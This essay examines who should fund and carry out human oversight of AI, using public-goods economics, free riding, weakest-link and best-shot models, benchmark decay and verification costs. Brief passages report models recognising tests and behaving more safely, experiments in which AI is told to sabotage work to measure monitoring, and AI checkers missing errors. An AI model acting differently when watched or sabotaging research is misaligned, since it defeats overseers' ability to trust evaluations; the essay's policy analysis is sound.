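# Who should fund and provide human oversight of AI? The public-goods case and its limits

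## What does overseeing AI involve, and what is a public good?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people understand what an AI system or its developer is doing and can correct or stop it. This requires testers, auditors, incident investigators and ordinary staff who check an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. Their work costs money, and many of the people it protects never pay for it. Economists study this problem in the theory of public goods, which writers on AI policy use to argue about who should fund oversight and who should carry it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that leading AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

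### The people and organisations involved

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build AI models, test them before release and decide how much outsiders may see. Deployers, such as hospitals, use the models. Specialist evaluators such as Apollo Research and the nonprofit METR test other organisations' models. Commercial auditors check a company's claims and practices for a fee.

Public evaluation institutes test models on behalf of governments. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart, formerly called CAISI, belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. ("Super intelligence" is the term NIST uses there for AI in general.)

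Insurers decide which losses from AI they will cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude them altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood. Donors pay for some of the research and testing that companies and governments do not fund, but their money can draw criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that directs charitable money towards AI safety among other causes.

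### From access to action

Overseeing AI involves getting access to a system or a company, testing or inspecting it, interpreting the results, and reporting them to someone with the authority to act. If one step fails, the work done in earlier steps may be wasted.

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but some evaluations need more access than that, according to *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. An outsider who wants to examine an unreleased model needs its developer's cooperation, which is mostly voluntary. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quoted one observer who attributed short testing windows and limited technical access to evaluators' need to stay on good terms with the companies. Even when a developer invites evaluators in, the terms of access are disputed. In November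 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had earlier spoken of, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes safety evaluations, which measure how readily a model causes or contributes to harm and how severe that harm would be. A tester might ask for instructions for self-harm, or ask an innocent question about the dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could injure someone. An audit is broader. The auditor checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. This includes verification, which means confirming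 that a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used to train a model. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors deep access to confidential information. They also want auditors to look at the whole organisation, because a model that passes every test can still be stored on poorly secured servers, or cause harm inside the company before any customer sees it.

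Somebody then has to interpret the results, which takes more than reading a score. Apollo Research (2026) warns of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. A clean result from such a model is weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internal workings, so solving this problem at the third link requires changes at the first.

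Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential material. They propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

The last step is acting on what the tests find, which is usually up to someone other than the tester. A developer can delay a release, add safeguards or retrain the model. There is at least some evidence that the whole process can work. The British and American institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed without being ordered to. Those cases are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a fix would be expensive or a developer disagrees with the finding.

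Incident investigators receive reports of failures or misuse, obtain records, establish the cause, help to limit the harm and share the lessons. The failure may involve a system that is not on sale. For example, one CAISSI publication listed by NIST sets out practices for incident readiness and response during training and evaluation.

Most everyday human oversight happens inside the organisations that use AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. Its worked example is a hospital where an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans.

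- A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, which they call real-time oversight.
- A system designer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy over many scans and retrains the tool (systemic oversight).
- A compliance officer uses patient reports to enforce legal and contractual duties, and can demand retraining (compliance oversight).

The radiologist cannot see a slow drift across thousands of scans, and the designer is not there when one scan goes wrong. Both also need enough understanding to notice a problem and enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues regard a lack of control as the most critical danger, because an organisation that has human oversight on paper can make a reviewer responsible for preventing harm without giving them any power to do so.

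### Oversight needed, oversight capacity and oversight achieved

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a vocabulary for this kind of failure. They say that an actor has oversight of a process to the extent that the actor understands it and exercises informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much of this the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is what actually takes place. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and achievement:

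oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Capacity does not appear in the formula. It makes oversight possible, but an organisation may leave it unused to save money or through negligence. Suppose a company's AI agents write 200 pieces of software a day that are risky enough to need expert review. The company's engineers have the time and skill to review 150, but because a launch is approaching, they review only 90. The gap is 110, of which 50 comes from a lack of reviewers and 60 from how the company chose to use the reviewers it has. If the company hires enough people to review all 200 but keeps the same priorities, the gap stays at 110. Funding can buy capacity, but whether anyone uses it depends on incentives and authority.

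Chan and colleagues wrote about the use of AI to automate AI research, but the distinction applies in other settings too. For example, a public institute with many skilled testers but no access to new models has the capacity for oversight but achieves little.

The quantities also need different measurements. To measure capacity, a company can instruct an AI system to sabotage its work in a controlled experiment and count how often the monitoring catches it. Time records show how many hours researchers spend on review, which is evidence of oversight achieved. A growing number of real attempts by AI systems to subvert research would point to rising demand. The most direct measure of the gap is the share of AI-written work that turns out to have defects, sorted by how closely people had checked it.

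Automation can widen or narrow the oversight gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, free researchers from routine tasks and can help with the checking. They also produce more work for people to check, and companies may respond by employing fewer people who understand it. Better data will not settle how much oversight is needed, because more oversight can cost money and slow research, and people disagree about how much of either to give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand for oversight rather than its absolute level. Any single figure for the shortfall in AI oversight depends on a judgement about that trade-off, even if the judgement is unstated.

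### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the modern idea of rivalry to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the idea of excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1959.

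| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a bowl of rice | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fish in the sea | Public good: a streetlight |

A public good is something that people can't be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. If Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, Sally can walk home by its light, and he can neither stop her nor lose anything by it. Rice is not a public good, because if Bob eats it, Sally cannot. A cinema screening isn't one either, because the cinema can turn Sally away, even though her watching the film doesn't use it up for Bob. Fish in the open sea don't qualify because, although no one can easily keep boats out, each catch leaves fewer fish for the next boat. The same distinctions apply between countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*,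 by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples of public goods.

A good's place in the table can change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts were a public good when anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology has made it practical to exclude listeners who do not pay. Cars would hardly be excludable if governments stopped prosecuting theft. Econlib's *Public Goods* treats excludability as the more important property in practice, because a business that can exclude non-payers has a reason to supply the good and seek as many paying customers as possible. The category of an AI test result may therefore depend on whether its owner publishes it.

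### Externalities and free riding

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the standard harmful example, and a beekeeper's bees pollinating a neighbour's orchard is a beneficial one. Every public good creates beneficial externalities, but not every beneficial externality comes from a public good. The neighbour gets free pollination even if other orchards could be excluded, in which case the pollination is not a public good.

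Free riding means benefiting from something others pay for while contributing little or nothing yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a radio station that anyone can hear and that would cost 150 to build. Bob and Sally each value the station at 100, so together they value it at 200 and it is worth building. If they split the cost, each gains 100 − 75 = 25. If Bob pays alone, he ends up with 100 − 150 = −50, while Sally gains the full 100. If neither pays, both get nothing.

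If Sally contributes, Bob gets 25 by contributing and 100 by holding back. If she doesn't, he loses 50 by contributing and gets 0 by holding back. He does better by holding back in either case, and so does Sally, so nobody builds the station and each misses the 25 they would have gained if both had contributed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is why economists expect markets to undersupply public goods. The argument assumes that people are rational and self-interested, and experiments have challenged its predictions to some extent. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI companies and countries, each of which may spend too little on safety in the hope of benefiting from what the others spend.

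### Who benefits, who pays and who does the work

In economics, whether something is a public good doesn't depend on how much it benefits people or whether everyone likes it. Food is a private good, even though it does more for human welfare than streetlights, which are a public good. National defence is a public good even though people want different amounts of it, because everyone in a country lives with the same army.

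The term does not mean "provided by government" either. A group of private listeners could pay a company to broadcast analogue radio, and the result would be a public good. A government can also produce something that is not one. In early November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Taxpayers fund that work, but outsiders cannot use findings that stay inside the government. (The silence is not total: NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about evaluation methods.)

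Who benefits from a piece of oversight, who pays for it and who does the work are separate questions. They are easy to confuse in national defence, where a government both raises the money and runs the army. Lighthouses show the difference more clearly. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that because no one can charge passing ships for using a lighthouse, nobody would build one for profit unless the state repaid the builder from a compulsory levy. Under that arrangement, ships benefit, the levy covers the cost, and a private builder can still do the work.

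AI oversight already varies in who pays for it, who does it and who benefits. When the British institute finds a flaw in an American model, British taxpayers have paid, government staff have done the testing, and users in other countries share the benefit. When a developer hires an auditor, the developer pays and a private firm does the work, though much of the benefit may still go to other people. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes this second arrangement, saying that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since public institutes also test models, but the complaint is about who chooses and pays the assessor, so it would stand even if everyone agreed that private firms should do the assessing.

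## Which parts of AI oversight are public goods?

AI oversight is a bundle of activities that belong in different cells of the economists' table, so it makes more sense to apply the tests of rivalry and excludability to each activity separately. For example, any number of people can use a published testing method at once, but the time an investigator spends on one company's accident is unavailable for another's.

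| Activity | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test methods and open tools | No | No | Public good |
| Secret test questions | Partly, because use wears them out | Yes | Club good with a limited life |
| Published audit | No | No | Public good |
| Confidential audit | No | Yes | Club good |
| Open incident database | No | No | Public good |
| Expert investigator's hours | Yes | Yes | Private good |
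| Company's monitoring of its own models | Yes | Yes | Private good with benefits to outsiders |
| Reviewer who checks one AI decision | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Training of future reviewers | Yes | Yes | Private good with benefits to outsiders |

Published test methods are the clearest public goods in AI oversight. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure. Developers use it to assess themselves, customers to choose products, funders to allocate money and regulators to decide when to intervene, and none of these uses interferes with the others. Published audits and incident databases that anyone can search have the same properties, though an industry body could turn a database into a club good by limiting access to its members.

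Somebody has to keep paying for open tools and published audits, even though they are free to everyone. Blomquist and colleagues point out that open tools, unlike a natural resource, need people to maintain them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often.

The time people spend checking AI outputs is not a public good. When a radiologist checks an AI tool's reading of a scan, the hospital pays for the radiologist's time and its own patient benefits. The radiologist can't spend the same ten minutes on another scan. If the hospital employs too few radiologists, free riding is probably not the reason, and a tight budget is more likely.

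A company's monitoring of its own models is mainly a private good. The staff who watch for misuse work for that company alone, and it gains when they catch fraud. But if they stop a customer from using the model in a cyberattack, the intended victims also gain, and they pay the company nothing. The company therefore has a reason to pay for some monitoring, but little commercial reason to consider the benefit to victims.

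### An investigator's hours and an investigator's findings

Suppose a team of investigators can handle one serious incident a month. If two companies have accidents in the same month, one has to wait, so the team's time is a private good. Once the team has published the cause, however, every developer in the world can read the report without keeping it from anyone else, which makes the finding a public good. Blomquist and colleagues similarly describe specialised talent, computing power and research funding as rivalrous and excludable, and the knowledge from safety research as often neither.

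This distinction matters when someone asks for money on public-goods grounds. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the capacity to absorb AI failures has "the classic structure of a public good", because its benefits are spread over many parties while the costs fall on those who must slow development or pay for standby capacity. But widely spread benefits are not enough to pass the two tests. A shared vocabulary for classifying incidents, like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency provides for nuclear incidents, passes both, but a standby response team does not, because it may be busy elsewhere in a crisis. Governments may still want to fund such a team, as they fund fire brigades, but they need to plan for simultaneous incidents.

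### What secrecy does to a finding

Confidentiality makes an audit finding a club good. Under the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues propose, everyone who receives the full audit report can read it without using it up, but the public can't read it. There are decent reasons to restrict access, since some details of a company's security are legitimately confidential and many would mean little to a reader without expert help. Publishing a summary makes the auditor's conclusion a public good, while the evidence behind it remains a club good. That is a workable compromise if readers of the summary have good grounds to trust the auditor, because they can't check the evidence themselves.

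Publishing a confidential audit report turns a club good into a public good that outsiders can learn from. Secret test questions, however, soon stop measuring much once they are published, because developers can train their models on them. Private use also makes the questions less useful, because a developer whose servers run the test can see them. For this reason, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), which classes benchmarks as public goods, recommends publishing the testing procedures and protecting the live questions.

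Keeping a benchmark's contents secret doesn't always make it a better test. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI companies, customers, funders and a regulator, and compared public benchmarks with ones whose contents the evaluator withheld. Secrecy narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real companies.

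### Public safety from a private sale

The reduction in catastrophic risk is the hardest case. Suppose a developer hires an auditor, who finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer fixes the problem. The developer bought the audit and may keep it secret. Yet everyone who might have died in an attack is now safer, including people who have never used the model, and nobody can exclude them from that safety. Vaccination is similar. A clinic can charge for a dose, and only one person can use it, but the lower chance of an epidemic is a public good. Blomquist and colleagues likewise separate the core good, safety, from the tools that produce it, which may be rivalrous or excludable.

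The argument works for catastrophes because almost everyone wants to avoid them. It is less convincing for broader meanings of "AI safety". Scott Barrett claims in *Why cooperate?*, a study of global public goods, that protecting human rights is such a good because abuses distress people who hear about them. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) objects in a *Book Review* that, if this were the reason, covering up a massacre might serve as well as preventing it, and more cheaply. What people collectively want can differ from what is desirable under some moral theory. Blomquist and colleagues list seven candidates for the public good in AI, ranging from controllable systems to human dignity and equitable development capacity. Controllable systems pass the two tests fairly easily, but development capacity consists partly of infrastructure and training, which are often rivalrous and not open to all.

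### Training the people who will check AI later

A place on a training course is rivalrous and excludable, and the skill belongs to the person who acquires it. But the employer who pays for the training can't stop that person from leaving, so later employers and the public get part of the benefit. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automation makes this worse. Experts acquire their judgement by doing routine work in junior jobs. When companies hand that work to AI, they stop producing the people who could later check the AI's work, which the paper calls the "Missing Junior Loop". No single company has much reason to keep junior jobs open to maintain the whole economy's future supply of experts.

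Catalini and colleagues also urge policymakers to treat verification infrastructure and "ground truth" (data reliable enough to check an AI system's output against) as public goods. But in the same paper they advise companies to build up such data as a competitive advantage, which would be hard if companies couldn't exclude others from using it. The data is therefore a club good that a government could pay to open, and they use "public good" to recommend a policy, not to describe the data.

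### Three ways in which contributions combine

A funder of a public good also needs to know whose contributions determine its supply. Economists traditionally assumed that supply was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the supply, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest does. Barrett applied the same three types to countries. According to Anomaly's summary of Barrett's book, slowing climate change depends on the combined efforts of many countries, eradicating polio depends on every country, and diverting an asteroid would take only one.

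Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, puts all three into one model. Each party *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, which costs it *cᵢ* per unit, and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. The chance that it works is *P*, which rises with the combined effort *F*. The expected payoff to each party is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where *F* is *x₁ + x₂* for the sum, *min(x₁, x₂)* for the weakest link and *max(x₁, x₂)* for the best shot.

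An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. Let *P = F/(1 + F)*, so each extra unit of effort helps less than the last. Two developers, A and B, each pay 1 per unit of effort. A safe system is worth 9 to A and 16 to B. If each had to provide safety alone, A would stop at 2 units and B at 3, because any more would cost them more than it was worth.

When total safety is the sum of both efforts, B supplies 3 units and A supplies none, since A already has more safety than it would have provided alone. Their combined benefit would be greatest at 4 units. Searching for flaws in a widely used model roughly fits this case, because an extra hour of testing by anybody may find something new. Contributing reports to an incident database is another example. The remedy is to raise the total by penalizing free riding. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, did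 this with trade sanctions against countries that refused to comply once a quorum had signed. Blomquist and colleagues compare the development of shared AI assessment standards to that case, and warn that without broad participation developers may move to places with lighter rules.

Protecting dangerous models from theft is closer to a weakest-link task. If several companies hold models that could help to build a weapon, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded one. In the numerical example, neither developer gains by doing more than the other, so they will settle on at most 2 units each, below the joint optimum of about 2.5. If each expects little from the other, they may settle on 1 unit or none. Giving more money to the better-protected company achieves nothing, but a minimum standard for everyone would help, as would assistance for those who can't meet it. Internationally, Blomquist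 and colleagues suggest putting basic safety capabilities and monitoring in place wherever companies develop or deploy AI.

The legal remedy also changes. Under strict liability, a party pays for a failure however careful it was. Varian shows that this does not in general produce the right effort in the weakest-link case, but that a negligence rule, which penalises only those who fall below a set standard of care, can. He also shows that if the parties' costs differ, adding more parties tends to make a system more reliable when reliability depends on total effort, but less reliable when it depends on the weakest link, which is discouraging for an industry that keeps gaining developers.

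A reliable way to detect when a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test would be a best-shot good, because once one team finds it, everyone can copy it. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of advances in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. In the numerical example, B may do all the work and supply 3 units. But if A has already supplied 2, B gets about 10.7 by relying on A's work and only 9 by paying for a better version, so the world is left with only 2 units when 4 would be best. The obvious remedy is to concentrate money on the few teams most likely to succeed and require them to share what they find.

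Hirshleifer concluded that under-supply is milder for weakest-link goods, and more severe for best-shot goods, than for goods that depend on the sum of contributions. The laboratory games in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed that ordering. Model security, a weakest-link good, may not benefit from this milder under-supply when developers are unsure how much security is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran games in which players had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could make up for another player's low contribution. AI developers face much the same uncertainty, and they are also commercial rivals.

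### Free riding between countries

When one country's institute gets a flaw fixed, foreign users benefit too. A finance minister elsewhere may therefore reasonably wonder why their country should test models that the British and Americans are already testing.

Some testing will happen even without cooperation if one country gains enough from it. The economist Mancur Olson called this kind of case a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues explain that in such a group, an actor has enough resources and incentive to provide a public good whatever others do. Suppose a testing programme costs 100 and is worth 150 to the United States and 10 to each of twenty smaller countries. The United States gains 50 even if it pays for the whole programme. But a privileged group can still provide too little oversight. Suppose a second programme also costs 100 but is worth 80 to the United States and 60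 to the other countries combined. The world as a whole would gain 40, but the United States would lose 20 if it paid for the programme alone.

The country that pays also decides what to test. Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power might set standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its technological lead, and that uncoordinated decisions can intensify a race. The paying country can also keep its findings to itself. If it found a flaw and the developer fixed it for everyone, foreigners would still get a safer model, but their own testers would learn nothing from the finding.

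Researchers disagree about what kind of cooperation problem this is. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state holds back on safety because it fears that rivals will spend the money on offensive AI or economic advantage. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) raises the possibility that it is instead an assurance problem, in which each side would willingly do its part if it were confident that the others would do theirs. If a government would still prefer to hold back on safety when it knew its rivals were being careful, only penalties or payments will change its behaviour. If it would not, reliable information about the others may be enough, although *The Tragedy of Productivity* also lists the difficulty of verifying software as an obstacle.

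The answer probably varies by task. Weakest-link tasks are assurance problems, since each party does best by matching the others up to a point, while tasks in which efforts add up invite ordinary free riding. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and governments would file their plans for specified emergencies. That could help with assurance, but it would do little about a country content to let others pay.

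A joint fund is a more direct answer to that second problem. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international "Safety Project" to pool contributions, because AI safety, as a public good, may be underfunded by default. The project would publish its safety findings but could reserve commercially valuable inventions for member states or license them cheaply to members. These member benefits would be a club good, used to persuade countries to help pay for the public good of safety research.

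### Is "global public good" a useful label?

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice brought prominence to the idea that AI safety is a global public good by calling for it to be recognised as one. Blomquist and colleagues, a group of more than a dozen researchers led from Oxford, examined the label in 2025. In its favour, they say that it shows governments how paying for common protection can serve their national interest, and why neither markets nor a single country will provide enough of that protection. They add that it lets negotiators borrow from institutions built for climate and public health.

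They also find several difficulties. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a state may refuse to share it with a rival. Monitoring tools and incident procedures are fairly easy to separate from capabilities, which is encouraging for oversight, but evaluation methods that need sophisticated AI reasoning are harder to separate. Companies may invest less in safety if everyone expects them to give their advances away. Poorer countries may suspect that uniform safety duties will slow their development to control a danger that richer countries created.

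The objection most relevant to funding is that treating safety as a public good may make it everyone's responsibility. A handful of developers and states create most of the risk, and there is a clear moral case that they should deal with it. If everyone is responsible, a developer could present controlling its own product as a gift to the world. The comparison with lighthouses encourages this mistake, because shipowners did not create the rocks. A developer that releases a dangerous model is more like a factory that emits smoke, since it creates the hazard itself.

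Calling AI oversight a public good describes who benefits from it and leaves open who should pay. Clean air is a public good, and governments still fine polluters. Varian's model can place responsibility mainly on one party. When protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the efficient fine falls on the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, which for a flaw in an AI model will usually be its developer. Climate negotiators adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to deal with unequal obligations among states. Blomquist and colleagues suggest beginning with national and regional rules, as happened in nuclear, aviation and food safety regulation, partly because this avoids the loss of accountability that can follow when people treat a problem as global from the start.

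This reply is sound economics. Blomquist and colleagues leave whether politicians and companies will understand the label that way as a question for research. In the meantime, people would cause less confusion by using "public good" for particular products, such as a published test or an incident report, and "externality" for the danger a developer has created.

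## Will developers and markets supply enough oversight on their own?

Developers and their customers pay for some oversight because AI failures cost them money. To judge whether they pay for enough, economists use a condition that Paul Samuelson set out in 1954. With a private good, each buyer keeps buying until one more unit is worth no more to them than it costs. With a public good, what matters is how much one more unit is worth to everyone together. Each person's or organisation's marginal benefit (MB) is the value they get from one more unit. Supply is right when these benefits add up to the marginal cost (MC) of producing that unit:

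MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

### Five developers and a shared testing programme

Suppose five developers could fund a programme that looks for ways that people could get AI models to help with crimes, and whose results anyone can use. Each unit of testing costs $6 million. The *q*-th unit is worth 2 − 0.2*q* to each developer and 40 − 4*q* to the rest of society, in millions of dollars. These numbers are invented, but the values fall as *q* rises because the first tests find the most serious flaws. The *q*-th unit is therefore worth 10 − *q* to the five developers together, and 50 − 5*q* once the rest of society is included.

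| Who decides | Benefit they count ($m) | Units bought | Cost ($m) | Net gain to everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 2 − 0.2*q* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The five developers as a club | 10 − *q* | 4 | 24 | 136 |
| Society as a whole | 50 − 5*q* | 8.8 | 52.8 | 193.6 |

A developer acting alone buys no oversight, because a unit costs $6 million and even the first is worth less than $2 million to it. If the five developers act as a club, they stop at 4 units, where the value of another unit to the club equals its cost (10 − 4 = 6). One more unit would then be worth about $30 million to everyone, five times its cost, but $24 million of that would go to people outside the club. The social optimum is 8.8 units, where the value of another unit to everyone equals its cost (50 − 44 = 6).

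Pooling by the industry therefore closes only part of the gap. The club supplies 45% of the best amount of testing but achieves 70% of the possible net gain, because the tests it buys are the most useful ones.

The club may also lose members. With five members sharing the cost equally, each gains $1.6 million. If one leaves, the other four will buy only 2.5 units, but the one that left will gain about $4.4 million without paying anything. A second departure would end the programme, so the remaining four may stay. The members could discourage leaving by keeping their results from outsiders, but then independent researchers and smaller developers would learn nothing from the tests.

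The size of the gap depends on how much of the benefit goes to people outside the industry. In this example, they get four-fifths of it. If they got none, the club would buy the right amount without help. The real share will vary with the kind of oversight, and the three models below assume different values for it.

### Benchmarks that wear out

Esposito and Zhang apply Samuelson's reasoning to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which people compare AI models. They break a benchmark score into parts:

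score = true quality + bias + (random error ÷ validity)

Bias is anything that makes scores misleading in a predictable way, such as training a model on the benchmark's questions. Validity is how well the benchmark distinguishes between the leading models. If validity halves, the random part of the error doubles, so a customer or regulator learns less from the same score.

A benchmark becomes less valid over time even if nobody changes it. A question helps to separate two models only if its difficulty is close to what they can do, so a question that every leading model answers correctly, or that they all fail, doesn't show which is better. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within eighteen months of its release. Leaks of test questions into training data speed up the decline, and easy questions are the most likely to leak.

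Whoever maintains a benchmark therefore has to keep buying new questions. In the model, the benchmark's producer captures only a share α of its value to society, where α is less than 1. The producer stops investing when α times the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, whereas Samuelson's condition counts the whole benefit. In the example of the five developers, α is 0.2 for the club and 0.04 for a single developer. Underinvestment follows from the assumption that α is below 1, so the practical question is how far below. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate α but list it among their questions for future research.

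They also expect the cost of new questions to rise faster and faster, because harder questions require rarer experts. In the example, if a unit of testing cost $10 million instead of $6 million, the social optimum would fall only slightly, from 8.8 units to 8, but the club would go from 4 units to none. Higher costs can therefore eliminate private supply while most of the testing is still worth doing.

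Esposito and Zhang support their claim that the experts are scarce with data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. This premium was 35% to 50% for those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks, and close to zero for routine tasks. After controls for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

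This is decent evidence that difficult work pays more, though it comes from one platform. It is little help in judging whether companies buy too few hours of that work, and Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that it doesn't measure the social value of a hard question. The platform's clients also hire experts to help train models, so some of the demand that raises good testers' pay may come from companies that want the same people to make AI more capable.

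#### Publishing the procedures but not the questions

Esposito and Zhang's recommendation to protect live questions but publish procedures comes from a second part of the model, in which a benchmark loses a fraction of its validity each year and gains some from new questions. Suppose new questions add 10 points a year. If the benchmark loses 20% of its validity a year while its questions are secret, validity settles at 50, where losses and gains are equal. If publishing the questions raises the loss to 50%, validity settles at 20.

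Publishing the procedures affects the gains, because outsiders can see who runs the benchmark, how it recruits question writers, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. This puts pressure on the producer to maintain the benchmark. Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of both effects, so the model can't confirm them, but the assumptions are reasonable. If the procedures were secret as well as the questions, the benchmark would be hard to copy, but outsiders would find it hard to trust.

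Trust matters because a developer gains from a benchmark that emphasises what its own model does well. In the theoretical model, the developer's incentive to influence the choice of questions grows with the commercial and regulatory stakes. Dave and colleagues make a related criticism of model cards (short documents that describe a model) and of many audit proposals. These set requirements for individual models and evaluations, but don't account for how competition over scores undermines the evaluations. Private spending on evaluation may therefore buy less useful oversight than the amount spent suggests.

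### Work that costs more to check than to do

A benchmark measures a model before people rely on it. Catalini and colleagues are mostly concerned with what happens afterwards, when companies give work to AI agents and somebody has to check it. For each task, their model compares two costs, which in simplified form are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expertise

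A company gives a task to AI if automating it costs less than a worker's wage. It pays for a check if the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on verifying the result. The cost of automating keeps falling because computing power grows as fast as companies can build it, but the expertise needed to check AI's work grows only as fast as people gain experience.

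A programmer sees some mistakes within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn that an investment was bad. Catalini and colleagues count the delay before an error shows as a cost because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it during that time.

Some tasks are cheap to automate but cost more to check than a company's budget allows. A company that cares only about its own profits will use AI for these tasks without checking the work. Suppose an agent does a task for $5 that a worker would do for $100, and an expert's check, which would catch every failure, costs $80. Without the check, failures cost the company an average of $30 per task and other people $100. Society should want the check, since it costs $80 and prevents $130 of harm. Even with the check, the agent is cheaper than the worker. But the company saves $50 per task by skipping the check.

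Checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other companies can use, which creates a free-rider problem in addition to the harm to outsiders. Catalini and colleagues represent both problems with the fraction of society's losses that a deployer has to bear, which plays a similar role to Esposito and Zhang's α. As this fraction approaches zero, so does the amount of checking, so they favour liability rules that would raise the fraction.

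#### The supply of people who can check

The loss of junior jobs makes the problem worse over time. In the model, expertise grows with practice and fades at a constant rate, so in the long run it is proportional to how much practice people get. If AI takes over half the practice and nothing replaces it, expertise eventually halves, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. Hiring only the best people may not help. For example, an expert who works twice as fast as a colleague but charges three times as much costs 50% more per check.

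Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mainly replaced work, while employment held steady or grew where AI assisted people. This fits the theory, but the loss of junior jobs today is only indirect evidence that there will be too few experts in ten years.

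Companies and schools could replace lost experience with simulated practice, which AI may make cheaper and better. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because AI can learn any task that can be simulated perfectly. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who correct AI systems create training data that helps the next system work without them. An expert can reasonably accept this paid work, because someone else will do it if they refuse.

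#### AI that checks AI

AI could do the checking when experts are scarce, at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but Catalini and colleagues argue that it may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. If an agent makes 100 mistakes, for example, a checker with different weaknesses might miss 10, while one with the same training might miss 60. In both cases, the company's records would show that it had checked everything.

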